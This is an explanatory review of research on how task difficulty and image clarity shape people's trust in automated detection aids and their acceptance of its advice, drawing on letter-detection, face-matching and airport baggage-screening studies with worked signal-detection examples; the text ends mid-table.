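# How task difficulty and image clarity affect trust in automated classifiers and detection aids, and the use of their advice

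## Trust, acceptance and two opposite effects of difficulty

Automated classifiers and detection aids are computer systems that label an image, raise an alarm or recommend a decision, while a person keeps the final say. One example is a baggage scanner that puts a red frame round a suspected knife. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) mentions others: a system that identified breast cancer about as accurately as human experts, the plant-naming phone app PlantNet, and software to help London's Metropolitan Police work through digital evidence. Psychologists who study human–automation interaction want to know how far people trust an aid, how often they follow its advice, and whether they follow it at the right times.

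Researchers often claim that people accept advice more readily when the task is hard. Ingram and colleagues cite a letter-detection experiment by Schwark and others (2010) that found this. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, expected the same of students steering simulated ships clear of each other, but found that they accepted advice less readily when the task was harder. Both results are possible because difficulty makes people doubt themselves, which raises acceptance, and makes the aid worse, which lowers it.

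### Trust is an attitude and acceptance is a behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most researchers in the field find this definition acceptable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking for a rating.

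Acceptance is whether the person then follows the advice or overrules it. Lee and See distinguish trust from acceptance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and acceptance is a behaviour, so other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour without being part of trust.

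Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024) of experiments that measured both trust in an aid and use of its advice. People who trusted an aid more did not reliably follow it more. When experimenters changed how often the aid was right, the effect on trust was more than twice as large as the effect on behaviour. How people rated an aid on blurred pictures therefore doesn't show whether they took its advice.

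The literature has no consistent term for using an automated aid's advice. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls it "dependence". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call it "reliance", and both Ingram's group and Pharmer's call it "compliance". "Acceptance" is the safer general word, since reliance and compliance also have narrower meanings, discussed below.

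Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the aid's actual performance. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the aid can do, and distrust when it falls short. They also define resolution, which is how closely trust follows changes in the aid's ability. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of clear pictures correctly and 60% of blurred ones, and a user rates it 7.5 out of 10 on the clear pictures and 7 on the blurred. The user's overall level of trust may be about right for the mixture, but its resolution is poor. Because it barely changes between clear and blurred pictures, it would be little help in deciding which label to check.

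### Alarms, silences and the four outcomes

When an X-ray screening aid raises an alarm, the screener has to decide whether to open the bag. Opening it because of a false alarm delays the passenger by a few minutes. But if the aid misses a knife and the screener follows the aid and lets the bag through, the knife gets on the plane.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), called these two responses compliance and reliance. Compliance is following the aid when it raises an alarm, and reliance is following it when it doesn't, by treating the item as safe or empty. In Meyer's example, a cockpit system warns of ice in the carburettor. The pilot complies by acting on the warning, and relies by leaving the carburettor alone as long as there is no warning. Both terms describe only observable behaviour and, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*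 points out, neither implies that trust is the cause.

Some counts show why the two need separate analysis. The figures are invented: 1,000 bags, of which 100 contain a knife.

| | Bag with a knife | Bag without a knife | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 90 (hits) | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Aid stays silent | 10 (misses) | 810 (correct rejections) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

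Knives are in 10% of the bags (their prevalence), and 90% of the aid's judgements are correct (its reliability). However, only half of its alarms are correct, compared with almost 99% of its silences. A screener who knew only the 90% figure would trust the alarms too much and the silences slightly too little. A single acceptance rate can be just as misleading, because a screener who ignored every alarm and cleared every bag would accept 82% of the aid's advice but catch no knives.

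The names in the table come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people or machines separate targets from everything else. The theory splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the aid tells bags with knives from bags without. The criterion is the amount of evidence it needs before it answers "target present". To work out d′, take the hit rate (90 of 100 knife bags, or 0.90) and the false-alarm rate (90 of 900 harmless bags, or 0.10), convert each into a position on a standard normal curve, written z, and subtract:

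d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56

A d′ of zero would mean that the aid performed at chance. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers. Here it is zero, so the aid has no bias towards "knife" or "no knife".

Suppose the manufacturer now lowers the criterion to −0.6 and changes nothing else. If the two curves are normal with equal spread, as the theory usually assumes, the aid catches 97 knives instead of 90, but its false alarms rise from 90 to about 223. Its sensitivity stays the same, while its reliability drops to 77% and only three in ten alarms are correct.

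Manufacturers tend to set alarm thresholds very low so as to miss few dangerous events, and most of the alarms then turn out to be false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. After enough false alarms, operators trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry wolf effect. Patton notes that when an aid is prone to misses, people are less willing to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. The cry wolf effect doesn't always appear, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

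A human viewer also has a sensitivity and a criterion. Blur or clutter lowers the viewer's sensitivity. An alarm may lower the criterion without changing sensitivity, so that the viewer now judges a smudge to be a blade when they would otherwise have dismissed it as a shadow. Signal detection theory also gives a formula for the best possible use of an aid, which researchers who use abstract detection tasks take as their benchmark.

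### Where difficulty belongs among the sources of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on trust in automation into three layers, and much of the later work starts from their model. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. It depends on factors such as age, culture and personality, and changes little. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, mood and the organisation one works in. *Trust in automated vehicles* adds weather, light and the user's self-confidence in the situation. Learned trust comes from experience. It has an initial part, which the person brings from similar systems or from the aid's reputation, and a dynamic part, which forms during use.

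Task difficulty belongs to the situational layer in this model. Ingram and colleagues put image clarity there as well, because an operator may have little control over the quality of incoming pictures. That seems right, but difficulty also affects the learned layer, because hard pictures produce errors and people learn from errors. The model on its own doesn't predict whether a harder task will raise or lower acceptance.

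### Self-doubt and visible errors

Pharmer and colleagues describe the two opposing effects and credit them to a model of human–automation teams that Wickens, Sargent and Walters published in 2024.

One effect of difficulty is that people who find a task hard have less confidence in their own judgement and rely more on the aid. This can be sensible, but people sometimes cling to an aid like a "concrete life preserver" (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), deferring to it when they could have told target from non-target better without it.

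For this to happen, the person has to feel the difficulty, and a task designed to be harder may not feel harder. In Patton's first experiment, people did a simulated warehouse job in an easier and a harder version. The harder version changed neither how much they used the automation nor their self-confidence. This is consistent with difficulty acting through self-doubt, but a lack of change is weak evidence for any mechanism. Rated trust may also rise with difficulty. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of people identifying threats with automated help, cites an experiment by Sato and others that found such a rise.

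Difficulty can also have the opposite effect, because a harder task makes the aid err more often too. If the person notices the errors, they trust the aid less and so accept its advice less often. Pharmer and colleagues mention false alarms as errors that people find especially easy to spot. They also point out that an aid that has got worse may still do better than the unaided person, in which case relying on it less makes the joint result worse.

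How much trust people lose after seeing an aid make an error seems to depend on how they did alone. In the experiment behind *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people looked at a series of images and later did 40 trials in which they had to pick out an image they had seen from one they had not. On each trial they chose, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, and rated their trust. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell more when the final answer was also wrong. It also fell somewhat more when the person's first choice had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant. After a correct recommendation, trust rose more when the person's first choice had been wrong.

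People working without an aid are right more often when the task is easy. An aid's error should therefore reduce trust more on an easy item than on a hard one, and a correct answer should raise trust more on a hard item. If that holds generally, difficulty lowers trust only when the aid makes enough extra errors to make up for each one doing less harm.

The two effects also differ in timing. Self-doubt can affect acceptance from the first hard picture, but people lose trust only after some experience of the aid making mistakes. Loss of trust should therefore grow over a session, and a short experiment may detect little of it. Visible errors lower acceptance specifically on hard items only if people realize that the errors cluster there or catch an error as it happens. Otherwise, trust falls overall, and acceptance drops just as much on easy items.

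Image clarity complicates this, because the aid's mistakes are harder to spot in unclear pictures. Ingram and colleagues argue that a classifier's performance is harder to evaluate on blurred or partly covered images, since the user can't be sure what they show. Suppose an aid mislabels 10 of 100 clear pictures and the user spots 9 of the mistakes, but it mislabels 30 of 100 blurred pictures and the user spots only 6. The aid makes three times as many mistakes on the blurred pictures, yet it seems more accurate to the user. Blur therefore makes users doubt themselves while hiding some of the mistakes that would otherwise counteract this by lowering their trust in the aid.

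A user who can't make out the image also can't confirm that a correct label is right, and may give it less credit than it deserves. Ingram and colleagues therefore predicted that on unclear images people would trust the classifier less when it was right and more when it was wrong. In Lee and See's terms, trust would lose resolution. Feedback should undo much of this, because a user who sees the correct answer after each trial learns of every error, however unclear the image was. Laboratory studies that give such feedback therefore differ from baggage screening jobs in which nobody finds out what was in the bag.

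### Hard for the person or hard for the aid

"Difficulty" has so far meant both how often unaided people get a task wrong and how often the aid does. The two often rise together, since heavy blur usually causes errors by both. But a task can be hard for only one of them. A knife lying edge-on behind a laptop may look like a thin line to a screener, while software that measures the density of materials detects it easily. Conversely, a classifier may mistake a toy car on a carpet for a computer mouse, when any adult can see what it is.

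If an item becomes harder only for the person, they doubt themselves more and should accept the aid's advice more often, which is appropriate if the aid is the better judge of such items. If an item becomes harder only for the aid, it makes more mistakes that the person can see, and acceptance should fall. Items commonly become harder for both at once. Whether acceptance then rises or falls depends on how strong each effect is, so no general rule about "hard trials" can predict it.

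In experiments, the designer decides how the two kinds of difficulty relate. Pharmer and colleagues programmed their ship-steering aid to err more often on harder problems, reasoning that rough seas and imperfect sensors would have the same effect on a real aid. If the aid's error rate were instead the same on easy and hard trials, participants would lose most of their reason to trust it less on the hard ones. Two studies can therefore both report the effect of "difficulty" on acceptance after changing different things.

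### How often people accept advice, and which advice

Ideally a person would accept all the correct advice and reject all the incorrect advice, but the average acceptance rate is a poor measure of how close anyone comes to that. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an aid that gets seven out of ten yes-or-no decisions right. A person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations, an acceptance rate of 70%, could get all ten decisions right or only four. All ten are right if the person accepts the seven correct recommendations and overrules the three wrong ones. Only four are right if the person accepts all three wrong recommendations along with four correct ones, and overrules the other three.

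Selectivity is the acceptance rate for correct advice minus the acceptance rate for incorrect advice. A person who accepts all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice has a selectivity of 100 percentage points, and one who can't tell them apart has a selectivity of zero.

In an invented example, an aid labels 100 clear photographs as showing a weapon or not, and 80 of the labels are correct. The user accepts 76 of the 80 correct labels (95%) and 4 of the 20 incorrect ones (20%), which makes 80 acceptances and a selectivity of 75 points. Because there are only two possible labels, rejecting the other 16 incorrect ones gives the right answer. The user therefore makes 92 correct decisions, 12 more than the aid alone.

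Now the photographs are blurry, but to keep the example simple, the aid still gets 80 out of 100 right. The user can no longer check the labels against the pictures, and accepts 80% of both kinds, which is 64 of the 80 correct labels and 16 of the 20 incorrect ones. Selectivity falls from 75 points to zero, and the number of correct decisions falls from 92 to 68. The user would now do better to accept every label without looking. Because the total is still 80 acceptances, an experimenter who recorded only the acceptance rate would conclude that blur had made no difference.

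## Letter-detection aids: errors on easy trials and advice on hard ones

People sometimes overrule an aid on trials where it never makes a mistake. In a laboratory study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), participants trusted an aid less when it missed easy targets, and then rejected its correct advice on difficult ones. Schwark, Dolgov, Graves and Hor (2010) reported that people use an aid more on trials they think are hard, which seems to be the opposite result.

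### An aid that misses easy targets

Participants in the 2006 experiments had to detect easy and difficult targets. According to Vohra (2023), in the Australian psychology thesis *The Effect of Perceived Task Difficulty on Reliance on Automated Facial Recognition*, the first study had three groups. One worked alone, one had an aid that missed only easy targets, and one had an aid that missed only difficult targets. Participants whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less than those whose aid missed difficult ones. Those with the less trusted aid also disagreed with it on about half of the difficult trials that contained a target, although it was right on all of them.

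In Meyer's terms, this aid had failed by staying silent, yet people stopped complying with its alarms. If misses were its only errors, every alarm was correct, and the best policy would have been to accept all the alarms and check the display whenever the aid was silent.

An aid that misses easy targets is more useful than one that misses difficult targets, because it finds the ones people tend to miss. In a hypothetical set of 50 easy and 50 difficult targets, a person working alone finds 48 of the easy ones and 25 of the difficult ones, for a total of 73. An aid that misses 20 easy targets finds the other 80. A person who accepts all its alarms, and searches for a target whenever it gives none, would find about 99. With an aid that misses 20 difficult targets instead, the same person would find only about 90. But if the person distrusts the first aid and overrules half of its alarms on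 difficult targets, the total drops to about 74, hardly better than working alone.

In the second study, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again led participants to trust the aid less and to disagree with it more on difficult trials. An aid that errs on both kinds of trial may also make more errors in total, so the first study better isolates the effect of how easy the failed trials were.

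Misses and false alarms had similar effects, which is a little surprising because Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, cites considerable evidence that false alarms do more damage. In the 2006 experiments, participants also seem to have lost trust in all of the aid's advice, not just in its alarms or just in its non-alarms.

Participants who had seen easy errors also lowered their criterion, meaning that they answered "target present" on weaker evidence, and they performed worse overall. Ignoring the aid would explain why they reported targets more readily yet rejected the aid's correct reports of one. Someone who uses an aid well needs little evidence to report a target after an alarm and a lot when there is no alarm. Someone who ignores it needs the same intermediate amount every time, and so rejects more alarms but reports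 more targets when there is no alarm. If trials without an alarm outnumber trials with one, the average criterion falls.

Madhavan and colleagues proposed that people judge an aid by what they themselves find easy. A person who sees it miss an obvious target infers that it is even worse at finding obscure ones. That inference is sensible for a human colleague but poor for software, because the targets that are hard for software may not be the ones that are hard for people. Madhavan and colleagues therefore suggested telling operators specifically what the aid can't do, so that they could better judge when it is more accurate than they are.

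### Worse errors or more visible ones

People also notice an aid's errors more easily on easy trials, which could lower their trust even if they infer nothing about the aid's ability. Without feedback, people whose aid misses only difficult targets might trust it more simply because they notice fewer errors.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) tested how a classifier's perceived accuracy depends on the difficulty of the items it gets wrong. Participants judged a classifier that sorted sentences and was always 73% accurate. They estimated its accuracy at 66% when its mistakes were on easy sentences and at 78% when they were on sentences that were impossible to classify. When the mistakes were on difficult sentences, the estimate didn't differ significantly from the true figure. The paper suggests that availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily, explains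 these results, because clear mistakes are easier to recognize and recall. The overestimate for impossible sentences fits this explanation well, since participants can hardly count a mistake against the classifier if they don't know the right answer.

Visibility probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In the three experiments of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which an AI system was supposed to highlight everyone, and then rated its performance. When the system missed people who were barely visible, ratings fell by about 30 points, so participants evidently noticed many of these misses. Ratings fell by about 12 points more when the missed people were easy to see. Even then, most of the drop came from the error itself. Correct detections did little to raise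 ratings, which were no higher when the system had found fifteen people than when it had found the only one present.

Ratings like these are a poor guide to behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured what people would pay to use an AI tool. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams of varying complexity. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a random price each time, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

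More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy trials and 25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected errors on easy trials to lower bids more, and had set five cents as a meaningful difference. However, errors on easy trials had a small but significant effect on a questionnaire about how useful participants found AI. The meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens likewise found clearer changes in attitudes than in behaviour.

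The design may explain the weak effect. Participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including the percentage of errors, so they were less likely to underestimate its accuracy. The diagrams also appeared in order of difficulty, which made it easy to notice that the tool failed only on the simple ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. This supports the remedy that Madhavan and colleagues proposed, since participants in effect received information about the tool's limits. However, participants were deciding whether to hire a tool and never had to weigh a particular piece of its advice against what they could see, so the study doesn't directly test a detection aid.

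### Advice on trials announced as hard

Vohra describes a study by Schwark and colleagues in which participants looked for the letter X among random letters and could use a detection aid. The experimenters told participants that the aid was not perfectly accurate and that its exact accuracy was unknown. They also announced before each trial how hard it would be. Participants were more likely to use the aid on trials they perceived as hard.

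Ingram and colleagues summarize the same result as greater acceptance "in trials with higher difficulty". The difference matters because an announcement can change what people expect without making the letters harder to find. If the announcements produced the effect, the experiment is evidence about expected difficulty, and it may not extend to blur or clutter that people discover for themselves. Neither summary gives the size of the effect or indicates whether the aid erred more often on hard trials. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a general claim that people accept advice more readily when a task is hard.

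Self-doubt is one possible reason for the result. Vohra describes another, based on work by Payne and others (1993), which is that people facing a demanding decision look for ways to save effort while staying accurate, such as accepting advice. Only the second explanation gives people a reason to use the aid when they are confident of finding the X if they search long enough.

Vohra also cites an experiment by Parkes (2013), in which participants read a case study about a company and made decisions about its future, first without a decision aid and then with one. Those who found the task harder reported relying on the aid more. However, both measures were self-reports, and Parkes didn't vary the task's difficulty between participants. Less able participants might have found the task harder and also needed more help.

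Vohra's own experiment came closer to isolating expectations. Psychology students judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Before they started, one group read that many people find it very easy to get above 90% correct without help, and the other read that many find it very hard to get above 60%. On each trial, participants answered on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 95% of the time, and answered again. Vohra measured how far the second answer moved towards the system's.

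The average movement was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.27 points in the "easy" group and 0.26 in the "hard" group. The analysis included only 43 participants instead of the planned 128, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The "hard" message also barely changed expectations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the "easy" group's rating of how challenging the task would be fell from 5.96 to 4.52, while the "hard" group's rose only from 5.6 to 5.85.

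Even a stronger message might soon wear off if it was announced only once. Across both groups, participants got 87% of the pairs right before they saw the system's answer, so anyone who had expected to struggle could have found out otherwise within a few minutes. Schwark and colleagues announced the difficulty before every trial, and their participants could compare hard trials with easy ones, whereas Vohra's participants heard about only one level of difficulty. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to assume that calling a task difficult will make people accept more advice. The effect may depend on how difficult the work feels, which Patton separated from its measured difficulty in an experiment with simulated ships.

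### How much trust a single error costs

The image-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* followed trust from one trial to the next, which the 2006 studies and the 2010 experiment did not. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. After each trial, they learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. Because they had only two pictures to choose from, they could also tell from this feedback whether the aid had been right.

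The average change in trust depended on all three answers:

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

The two remaining combinations were too rare to analyse. An error lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. An aid that is right 70% of the time gives just over two correct recommendations for each wrong one, too few to make up the loss, while an aid that is right 80% of the time gives four. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

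The finding that an aid's error lowers trust more when the person had been right alone comes from the first two rows (p = 0.07), where everyone ended up with the wrong answer. Trust fell by only 3.7 points among people who kept their own correct answer. By these averages, an error lowers trust more when the person was right alone only if people switch from their correct answer to the aid's wrong one nearly two times in five, which they would rarely do when the target is obvious.

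The table therefore doesn't show that errors on easy items reduce trust more, and it may even suggest the reverse. Correct recommendations earned the most trust when they fixed the person's mistake, so an aid that misses easy targets but finds all the difficult ones should gain trust on the difficult ones. Madhavan and colleagues, however, found that people trusted such an aid less.

This comparison is rough because the memory experiment wasn't designed to vary difficulty. Participants chose between two pictures, so a guess would be right half the time, and a correct first answer is therefore weak evidence that the item was easy. Someone who guessed right has no reason to think the aid made a stupid error. The changes also varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of more than 4 points after errors.

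Feedback may matter more. Participants in the memory experiment learned of every error and every success. Without feedback, people may even count a correct alarm as a false one if they still can't see the target. An aid that is good only at difficult targets would then lose trust when it visibly failed but gain little when it was right. The small effect of easiness in the study by Anthis and colleagues fits this explanation, since those participants also learned how each demonstration had turned out. However, the train ratings suggest that people dislike errors on easy tasks more than errors on hard ones, even when they notice both.

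### Why both results can be true

Schwark and colleagues compared hard trials with easy ones, while Madhavan and colleagues compared people whose aids had made different errors. Both effects could appear in a single experiment. For example, people whose aid errs only on difficult targets might accept 60% of its advice on easy trials and 80% on hard ones, while people whose aid errs on easy targets might accept 40% and 50%. Both groups would accept more advice on hard trials, and errors on easy targets would lower acceptance on both kinds of trial. The 50% rejection rate that Vohra reports from the 2006 study is therefore compatible with people generally accepting more advice on hard trials.

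The effects may also depend on each other, because people can check the advice by looking on an easy trial but have to rely on their beliefs about the aid on a hard one. Spain found some evidence for this with 115 participants who searched simulated radar images for hidden enemy targets. Each had an aid that was described as either an expert or a novice and that stated how confident it was. These descriptions influenced trust and acceptance mainly when the image quality was poor.

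If so, a person's opinion of the aid, good or bad, matters more on hard trials. Participants in the 2010 experiment knew that their aid was imperfect, but the experimenters gave them no particular reason to think it incompetent. The easy-miss group in 2006 had seen their aid miss targets that they could find themselves. People who doubt their own eyes have reason to accept advice only if they think the aid is likely to do better. A good test would announce the difficulty of each trial, as Schwark and colleagues did, and vary whether the aid's errors fall on easy or hard targets. If beliefs about the aid matter most on hard trials, the two groups should differ more in how often they accept its advice on those trials than on easy ones.

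Feedback should also change the outcome. Without it, people would mostly learn about easy errors, such as the wrong labels on clear pictures in the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, and might never discover that the aid is excellent at finding obscure targets. Easy errors should therefore do the most damage in jobs where people rarely find out whether the aid was right about hard cases.

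## Baggage X-ray aids: students with a fictitious scanner and certified screeners at work

People may trust or distrust an aid they have never seen at work. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, examined two attitudes that could explain this, using a fictitious weapon detector whose performance ranged from ambiguous to obvious. One was people's stated propensity to trust machines, and the other was their implicit attitude, an automatic liking or dislike of automation that they may not be aware of. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire for measuring the stated propensity, in which people rate six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", from 1 to 5.

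Both attitudes should matter more when the detector's performance is ambiguous, because people who can't check its advice by looking at the image have to rely on their opinion of the detector. Spain's experiment with radar images suggested this.

Attitudes also seem to affect whether students use an aid at all. In an experiment by Drzakowski, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and could choose to use an automatic screener. Those who trusted and liked it more used it more. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice from an aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. Among those who took advice, people who liked the aid better than the person came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later,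 neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they took. Perhaps attitudes matter less once people have some experience with their advisers.

Professional screeners have much more experience with X-ray images than students do, and a target they miss at work could be a real bomb. A Swiss research group has tested several hundred screeners with simulated aids.

### How much an alarm is worth

Explosives detection software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosive material. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a security research centre in Zurich, describes two ways of using it. In most countries, every bag that sets off an alarm goes straight to a second screener, who searches it by hand. In others, the first screener looks at the framed area and decides whether the alarm is real. The software is an aid only in the second case, because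 the first screener can overrule it.

Explosives are very rare in passengers' bags. Airports add simulated threats by inserting recorded images of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and by sending testers through with dummy ones. Even so, only 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain real or simulated explosives, so most alarms are false even if the detection software is good.

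The numbers are easiest to see in the experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. Their simulated aid had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, and 4.2% of the images contained a bomb. The share of alarms that were true is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

(0.042 × 0.75) / (0.042 × 0.75 + 0.958 × 0.09) = 0.0315 / 0.1177 ≈ 27%

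The share of images without an alarm that nevertheless contained a bomb is:

(0.042 × 0.25) / (0.042 × 0.25 + 0.958 × 0.91) = 0.0105 / 0.8823 ≈ 1.2%

The actual counts were 12 true alarms, 34 false alarms, and 4 missed bombs among the 338 images without an alarm, which give nearly the same percentages.

By this calculation, an alarm raises the probability of a bomb from about 4% to 27%, while no alarm lowers it to about 1%. Even if a screener correctly thinks that most alarms are false, ignoring them can still be a mistake, given the harm a missed bomb could do. The value of an alarm also depends on how rare bombs are. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, only 8% of alarms would be true if 1% of bags contained a bomb.

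Frequent false alarms can produce the cry wolf effect, in which screeners start to ignore alarms, including correct ones. The absence of an alarm can lead to a different mistake, called an omission error. Because the aid is nearly always correct when it gives no alarm, screeners may stop searching those images carefully and miss a bomb that the aid has also missed.

### Electronics in trays and in packed bags

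Airports with modern detection software can let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the X-ray images more cluttered. Huegli and colleagues studied how leaving laptops in bags affects screeners' use of the software. They recruited 100 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed data from 98, because two had received the same participant number by mistake.

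The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives inside electronic devices. Half of the devices were laptops, and the rest were everyday objects such as water kettles. One group saw the devices in trays without the aid, a second saw them in trays with the aid, and a third saw them in packed bags with the aid. The aid responded to explosives but not to guns or knives. Packing the devices into bags made the task harder for the screeners, but the aid's hit and false-alarm rates were the same for bags and trays.

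Screeners learned the aid's hit and false-alarm rates at the start and practised on 56 images with feedback. They then had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images, without feedback. The table shows how the two groups with the aid responded. The last row combines their responses to bombs with and without an alarm.

| | Devices in trays (easier) | Devices in bags (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the image after a true alarm | 58% | 46% |
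| Rejected the image after a false alarm | 13% | 8% |
| Cleared a bomb that set off no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| Cleared a harmless image with no alarm | 91% | 97% |
| Bombs found in total | about 54% | about 39% |

When the devices were in trays, screeners with the aid found more bombs than those without it. But both groups would have found more by simply following the aid, which detected 75% of the bombs. When the devices were in bags, screeners ignored more than half of the true alarms and missed most of the bombs the aid did not flag.

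Clutter didn't make every target harder to find. Screeners found guns easily in all conditions, and they were slightly better at finding knives when the devices were in bags, which surprised the researchers. The label "difficult" is therefore accurate for bombs, whose wires and batteries look much like the insides of a laptop, but not for guns or knives.

Of the screeners with the aid, 59 completed a 12-item trust questionnaire. Trust had no significant correlation with compliance (r = −0.11) or with reliance (r = 0.14). The paper doesn't compare average trust between the two groups, so it doesn't show whether screeners trusted the aid less when the images were harder.

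### How difficulty can lower compliance and raise reliance

The aid was equally accurate in both conditions, so its errors gave screeners no more reason to distrust it when the devices were in bags. If difficulty affected screeners only by making them doubt themselves, they should have accepted more of the aid's advice, but they accepted fewer of its alarms and agreed with it more often when it raised no alarm.

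Huegli and colleagues attribute this to how well screeners can check the advice. When an image is clear, a screener can look inside the red frame, recognize a bomb and act on the alarm. In a cluttered image the bomb is harder to recognize, and since most alarms are false, the screener dismisses this one too. A screener can also sometimes see that the aid has missed a bomb in a clear image, but not in a cluttered one.

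A simpler reason also lies in how compliance and reliance are measured. Anything that makes screeners clear more images will lower compliance and raise reliance, even if they ignore the aid. Hard-to-see bombs have this effect because a screener who sees nothing suspicious normally clears the bag.

So a lower compliance rate doesn't prove that the aid had less influence. It is better to compare how often screeners rejected bombs with and without an alarm. With the devices in trays, they rejected 58% of the bombs that set off an alarm and 40% of those that didn't, a difference of 18 percentage points. With the devices in bags, the figures were 46% and 18%, a difference of 28 points. By this measure, alarms influenced screeners more on the harder images, as we would expect if they doubted themselves more on those images. The comparison is rough because only 4 of the 16 bombs set off no alarm,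 and those 4 may have been harder to see than the other 12.

A rough calculation from the same averages suggests that screeners were about equally good at telling true alarms from false ones in both conditions, with a sensitivity of about 1.3. Their criterion rose from about 0.5 to 0.75, so they seem to have required more evidence before rejecting a cluttered bag. One possible reason is that nearly every cluttered bag contains some shape that might be a threat, so rejecting them all would stop the queue. However, the difference in responses to false alarms (13% and 8%) wasn't statistically significant. If it was only chance, screeners lost some of their ability to recognize true alarms, as Huegli and colleagues argue.

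A single acceptance rate would hide these findings. Excluding images with guns and knives, the screeners' acceptance rate for the aid's advice was about 82% with the devices in trays and 87% with the devices in bags. An experimenter with only this figure would conclude that people accept more advice when the task is hard. The increase came almost entirely from harmless images without an alarm, which were by far the most common kind. Even selectivity rose, from about 72 to 79 points, although screeners found fewer bombs.

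The study also can't show whether the aid helped screeners search packed bags, because no group searched packed bags without it. Screeners who had the aid found fewer bombs in bags than in trays, but they might have found even fewer without it.

Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave their electronics in their bags, but sending every bag that sets off an alarm to a second search. The first screener would still inspect each image, since the software misses some bombs. With this aid, the policy would find at least three quarters of the bombs, but about 9% of harmless bags would also be searched. Simulations that CASRA cites suggest that airports can search about 5% without more staff, so the policy might be practical only with software that raises fewer false alarms.

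Airports can also give screeners clearer pictures. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2026) reports that professional hold-baggage screeners detected bombs substantially better with 3D images than with two flat views of the same image quality. The newsletter calls this particularly important for complex bags.

### Complete bombs and bare explosives

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 122 airport screeners. It varied the difficulty of the target instead of the clutter around it. The easy targets were complete bombs, with a battery, detonator and wires that screeners learn to recognize in training. The difficult ones were bare explosives, which often look like a harmless lump of organic material.

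Each screener worked with one of three simulated aids. One had error rates similar to those of software in use at airports, and another raised far fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third represented a policy of switching the software on for only a quarter of bags, so that passengers couldn't predict which ones it would check. CASRA gives the figures:

| Aid | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners acted on |
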